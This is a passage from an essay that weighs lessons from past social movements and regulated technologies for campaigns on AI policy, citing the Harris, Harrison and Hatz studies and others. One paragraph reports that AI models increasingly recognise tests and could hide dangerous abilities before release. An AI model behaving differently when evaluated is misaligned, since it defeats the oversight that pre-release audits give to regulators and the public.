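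In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) found this mistake in research on economic growth. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control of workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression) and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth within East Asia but 7% across the wider sample, where countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly. Geddes warned that such a simple test could not rule out an effect of repression on growth.

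Research on protest has the same problem. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, the sociologist Doug McAdam describes his study with Hilary Boudet of 20 American communities facing large energy projects with officially recognised environmental risks. Only one produced an opposition movement, and 24 of the 28 protests took place there. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for its jobs. A researcher who started from well-known local protests would have missed nearly all of this.

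Successful campaigns are also hard to interpret because several things usually change at once. One account of the ozone treaty credits a chemical company's search for profit, and another credits agreement among scientists. *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* argues that both are inadequate and that one of two rival policy networks won by recruiting allies from the other. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* credits advances in substitute chemicals. A campaigner could take the treaty as a reason to seek companies' support, fund scientists, recruit opponents or wait for better technology.

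Writers may also give too much credit to people or tactics they favour. William Wilberforce's sons published a five-volume life of their father in 1838. According to the historian Mark Smith, in *Dissimulation as an Editorial Strategy in the Life of William Wilberforce*, the sons treated the contribution of Wilberforce's fellow abolitionist Thomas Clarkson shabbily. Clarkson had travelled the country collecting evidence and organising support, so a reader who trusted the sons would overestimate Parliament's role relative to the campaign outside it.

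A case study of a success can still show that something is possible, and letters or minutes can show why a particular official changed their mind. *Insights and Pitfalls* adds that critics of such studies sometimes disagree about which outcome a study is trying to explain and what it should compare the cases with. But to learn how often a tactic works, researchers have to start from attempts rather than successes, as Baumgartner and colleagues did when they sampled issues that lobbyists were working on and found that most campaigns failed.

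### The Sentience Institute's comparison

Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, drew on the Sentience Institute's five case studies (antislavery, anti-abortion, the death penalty, prisoners' rights and Fair Trade) and several by other researchers. Harris scored each movement on how much it changed institutions, behaviour and public opinion, how much acceptance it won from the institutions it targeted, and how it divided its resources among tactics. Harris then looked for correlations between the scores, and separately for findings that recurred in several cases.

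The more successful movements tended to spend more on education and changing attitudes, and less on campaigning against companies or negotiating with them. Legislatures sometimes acted without public support, and politicians' own attitudes affected the result more than public opinion did. Movements also seemed to do better when respected professionals spoke up before the campaign sought mass participation.

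Harris had doubts about incremental tactics. Lawsuits over American prison conditions may have encouraged the building of more prisons, and Fair Trade campaigners' work with large companies seems to have lowered certification standards. The Fair Trade example is a warning for supporters of AI audits, who also need a standard that companies cannot weaken. But Harris noted that demanding everything early could also backfire, as when some American states abolished the death penalty in the early 20th century and then brought it back. Harris therefore advised advocates to reduce the risks of incremental reform rather than abandon it.

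This comparison is better than a collection of success stories because it includes movements that achieved little. The correlations are still weak evidence. Harris created 43 measures, which form 903 pairs. If none of the measures were related, testing every pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 45 significant results by chance. Harris did not test every pair, but left out some significant correlations that seemed misleading. Personal judgement therefore affected both the scoring and the selection of results. The finding about companies also has other possible explanations, such as antislavery campaigners having had much longer to succeed than Fair Trade campaigners.

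Harris's companion piece, *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology* (2021), says the institute relied mostly on secondary sources and looked for likely causes, usually without estimating how much each contributed. It also preferred movements that resembled animal advocacy, in which the campaigners are not the intended beneficiaries. But people who fear an AI catastrophe expect to be among its victims, and none of the institute's five cases concerned a dangerous technology. The findings are therefore more useful for suggesting questions about an AI campaign than for deciding how to run one.

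### Harrison's study of protests against technologies

Charlie Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, chose cases closer to AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had argued in a book that societies almost never hold back general-purpose technologies for long. Harrison replied that electricity and the printing press are poor comparisons because individual inventors developed them, whereas a few rich companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore studied restraints on technologies with similar commercial or strategic forces behind them, and estimated how much protest, broadly defined, had raised the chance of each restraint.

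| Restraint | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harvard cancels a test of equipment for dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel a similar experiment | 10–30 |
| Sweden gives up its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Britain adopts stricter climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
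| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Governments tighten the ozone treaty from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe stops approving new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s | 30–50 |

Genetically modified crops may be the most relevant case. Companies expected large profits from them, and no disaster had shown them to be dangerous. Public opinion in Europe still turned against them between 1996 and 1999, and campaigners talked more about injustice than about risk. Harrison also concluded that activists can influence policy on technologies with great strategic value, as they did in Sweden and Kazakhstan.

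The cases support the claim that protest has sometimes helped to restrain a technology despite powerful interests. They cannot show how often it does, because Harrison looked for cases of restraint in which protest might have mattered. Harrison acknowledged that the estimates are personal judgements made after two to four hours of research on each case, and disclosed having taken part in AI protests.

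Harrison first defined the effect of protest as 100% minus the chance of success without protest. A commenter, Jobst Heitzig, found that this was a mistake. If protest raised the chance of a decision from 40% to 50%, its effect would be 10 percentage points, but Harrison's definition would give 60. Harrison agreed and edited the study, which now defines the effect as the chance of success with protest minus the chance without it.

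Some of the comparisons are also out of date. Harrison expected weaker opposition because he thought AI companies lobbied less than biotechnology companies, which had spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States from 1998 to 2003. Since Harrison wrote, AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections. Although election spending isn't lobbying, Harrison's reason for expecting weaker opposition no longer holds.

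### What researchers take from nuclear history

Nuclear technology is the most common comparison for AI in proposals about catastrophe and international security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the technology's early years, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many acknowledge that AI is harder to inspect than uranium, changes faster and belongs mostly to private companies.

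Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful despite these differences. It supplies concepts such as deterrence, and it makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the American version of that proposal, the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection.

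Hatz's review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but weaker evidence that using it improves policy. Hatz included only works that drew insights from the nuclear domain and made recommendations about AI, which leaves out anyone who studied the comparison and found no useful lessons in it. Hatz also notes that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check what would have happened if governments had chosen differently.

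### Speed, future harm and widespread use

Campaigners against tobacco had decades to correct their mistakes. Congress gave a federal agency power over cigarettes 45 years after the surgeon general's 1964 report, and cigarettes had changed little in that time. AI changes faster than legislatures work. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

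This speed weakens the strategy of accepting a partial law and improving it later. It strengthens the case for letting a regulator update the rules, and it supports Callander's argument that government should create its authority early. But early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma".

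The worst harms from AI are also still in the future. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that have already caused documented harm, such as fraud and fake intimate images, from others that are uncertain but could be severe. Car-safety campaigners in 1966 could point to people killed on the roads every day. Frontier AI campaigners have fewer victims to put before a committee, so they can rely less on personal stories and will find it harder to use a disaster to push for a law. Ozone is a more encouraging precedent, because the United States first banned some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals in the late 1970s, before scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985.

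Tests may not fill the gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently in emissions tests, but only because the company had programmed them to. When models can recognize tests, audits that rely on testing before release are weaker, and incident reports and whistleblowers are more valuable.

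AI has far more uses than cigarettes or refrigerants. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and in September OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users. Many voters and businesses would therefore lose something if governments halted development. Harrison adds that AI companies have no obvious substitute to sell, whereas DuPont could hope to profit from replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Widespread use thus weakens a campaign for a ban and makes it harder to divide the industry over one. It is less of an obstacle to safety duties on developers, since Congress regulated car design when most American households already owned a car. It also helps campaigners build alliances of convenience, because AI affects musicians, parents and warehouse workers as well as people who fear catastrophe.

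### Few developers and great strategic value

Frontier AI resembles the earlier industries in having few developers. A reader's comment on Roger Pielke's newsletter quotes Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, saying that only 38 companies made ozone-depleting chemicals and that "you can put them all in one room". Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. A regulator can inspect 12 companies, and a coalition can divide them by winning over only one or two. But a small group can also organise more easily against a law. Controlling developers also becomes less effective once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because anyone can then copy the model. The best models released this way are Chinese and only some months behind the leading models.

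Neither cigarettes nor refrigerants gave a country a military advantage. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) warned that AI could set off destabilising arms races. They also pointed out that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI's military value strengthens the argument that regulation would help China, and gives the president more reason to resist Congress. But it can also help a coalition that wants security standards or export controls, much as war with France helped abolitionists in 1806.

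International agreement on AI may be harder to reach than it was on ozone. By one estimate that Harrison cites, the United States would have gained about $3.5 trillion from carrying out the ozone treaty by itself, and it would have spent $21 billion to do so. No comparable estimate exists for a country that slows its own AI developers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that racing may be against countries' shared interests if it means cutting corners on safety, but a government that expects its rivals to race anyway may not be persuaded.

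### Disagreement among experts

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 7% for jobs. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control. Most researchers (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

An earlier survey seems to point the other way. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median researcher in 2023 gave a 5% chance of an outcome like human extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone can believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for such probabilities hides how uncertain they are. The O'Donovan survey is also limited, because about 4% of the people invited gave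 usable answers, and they answered in mid-2024, two years before AI agents broke into outside companies' systems.

This dispute weakens any campaign that asks legislators to defer to scientists, as tobacco-control advocates could after 1964. It does less damage to campaigns for disclosure and incident reporting, which people can support because they are unsure. The Singapore document says policymakers could help research by getting more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. It was written to record where AI researchers agree, so it cannot show how much disagreement remains.

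### The view that AI is not exceptional

Some scholars think people exaggerate AI's novelty, as they did with earlier technologies. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the nuclear comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. On this view, campaigners should ask for the inspections, standards and liability that worked for other products.

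History gives this view some support. Cigarette companies said smokers chose their risk, and car makers blamed drivers, so each had a reason why ordinary safety rules did not fit its product. After 1945, prominent people thought atomic energy required an international monopoly, but governments never created one and relied instead on treaties, inspectors and national regulators. Most of AI's unusual features also have a precedent, such as future harm in the ozone case or widespread use in the case of cars.

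The argument is weaker when these features are taken together. None of the three regulated industries had a product that was changing this fast, was useful to armies and could, in the view of many of its own researchers, cause an irreversible disaster. Nuclear weapons come closest, but governments owned them and knew what they could do.

RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. It is responding to critics of the comparison, who say that nuclear technology had a clear line and AI does not. States settled on controls they were willing to accept, even where stronger ones were available. Legislators have drawn a similar line for AI at 10^26 operations, which they can change.
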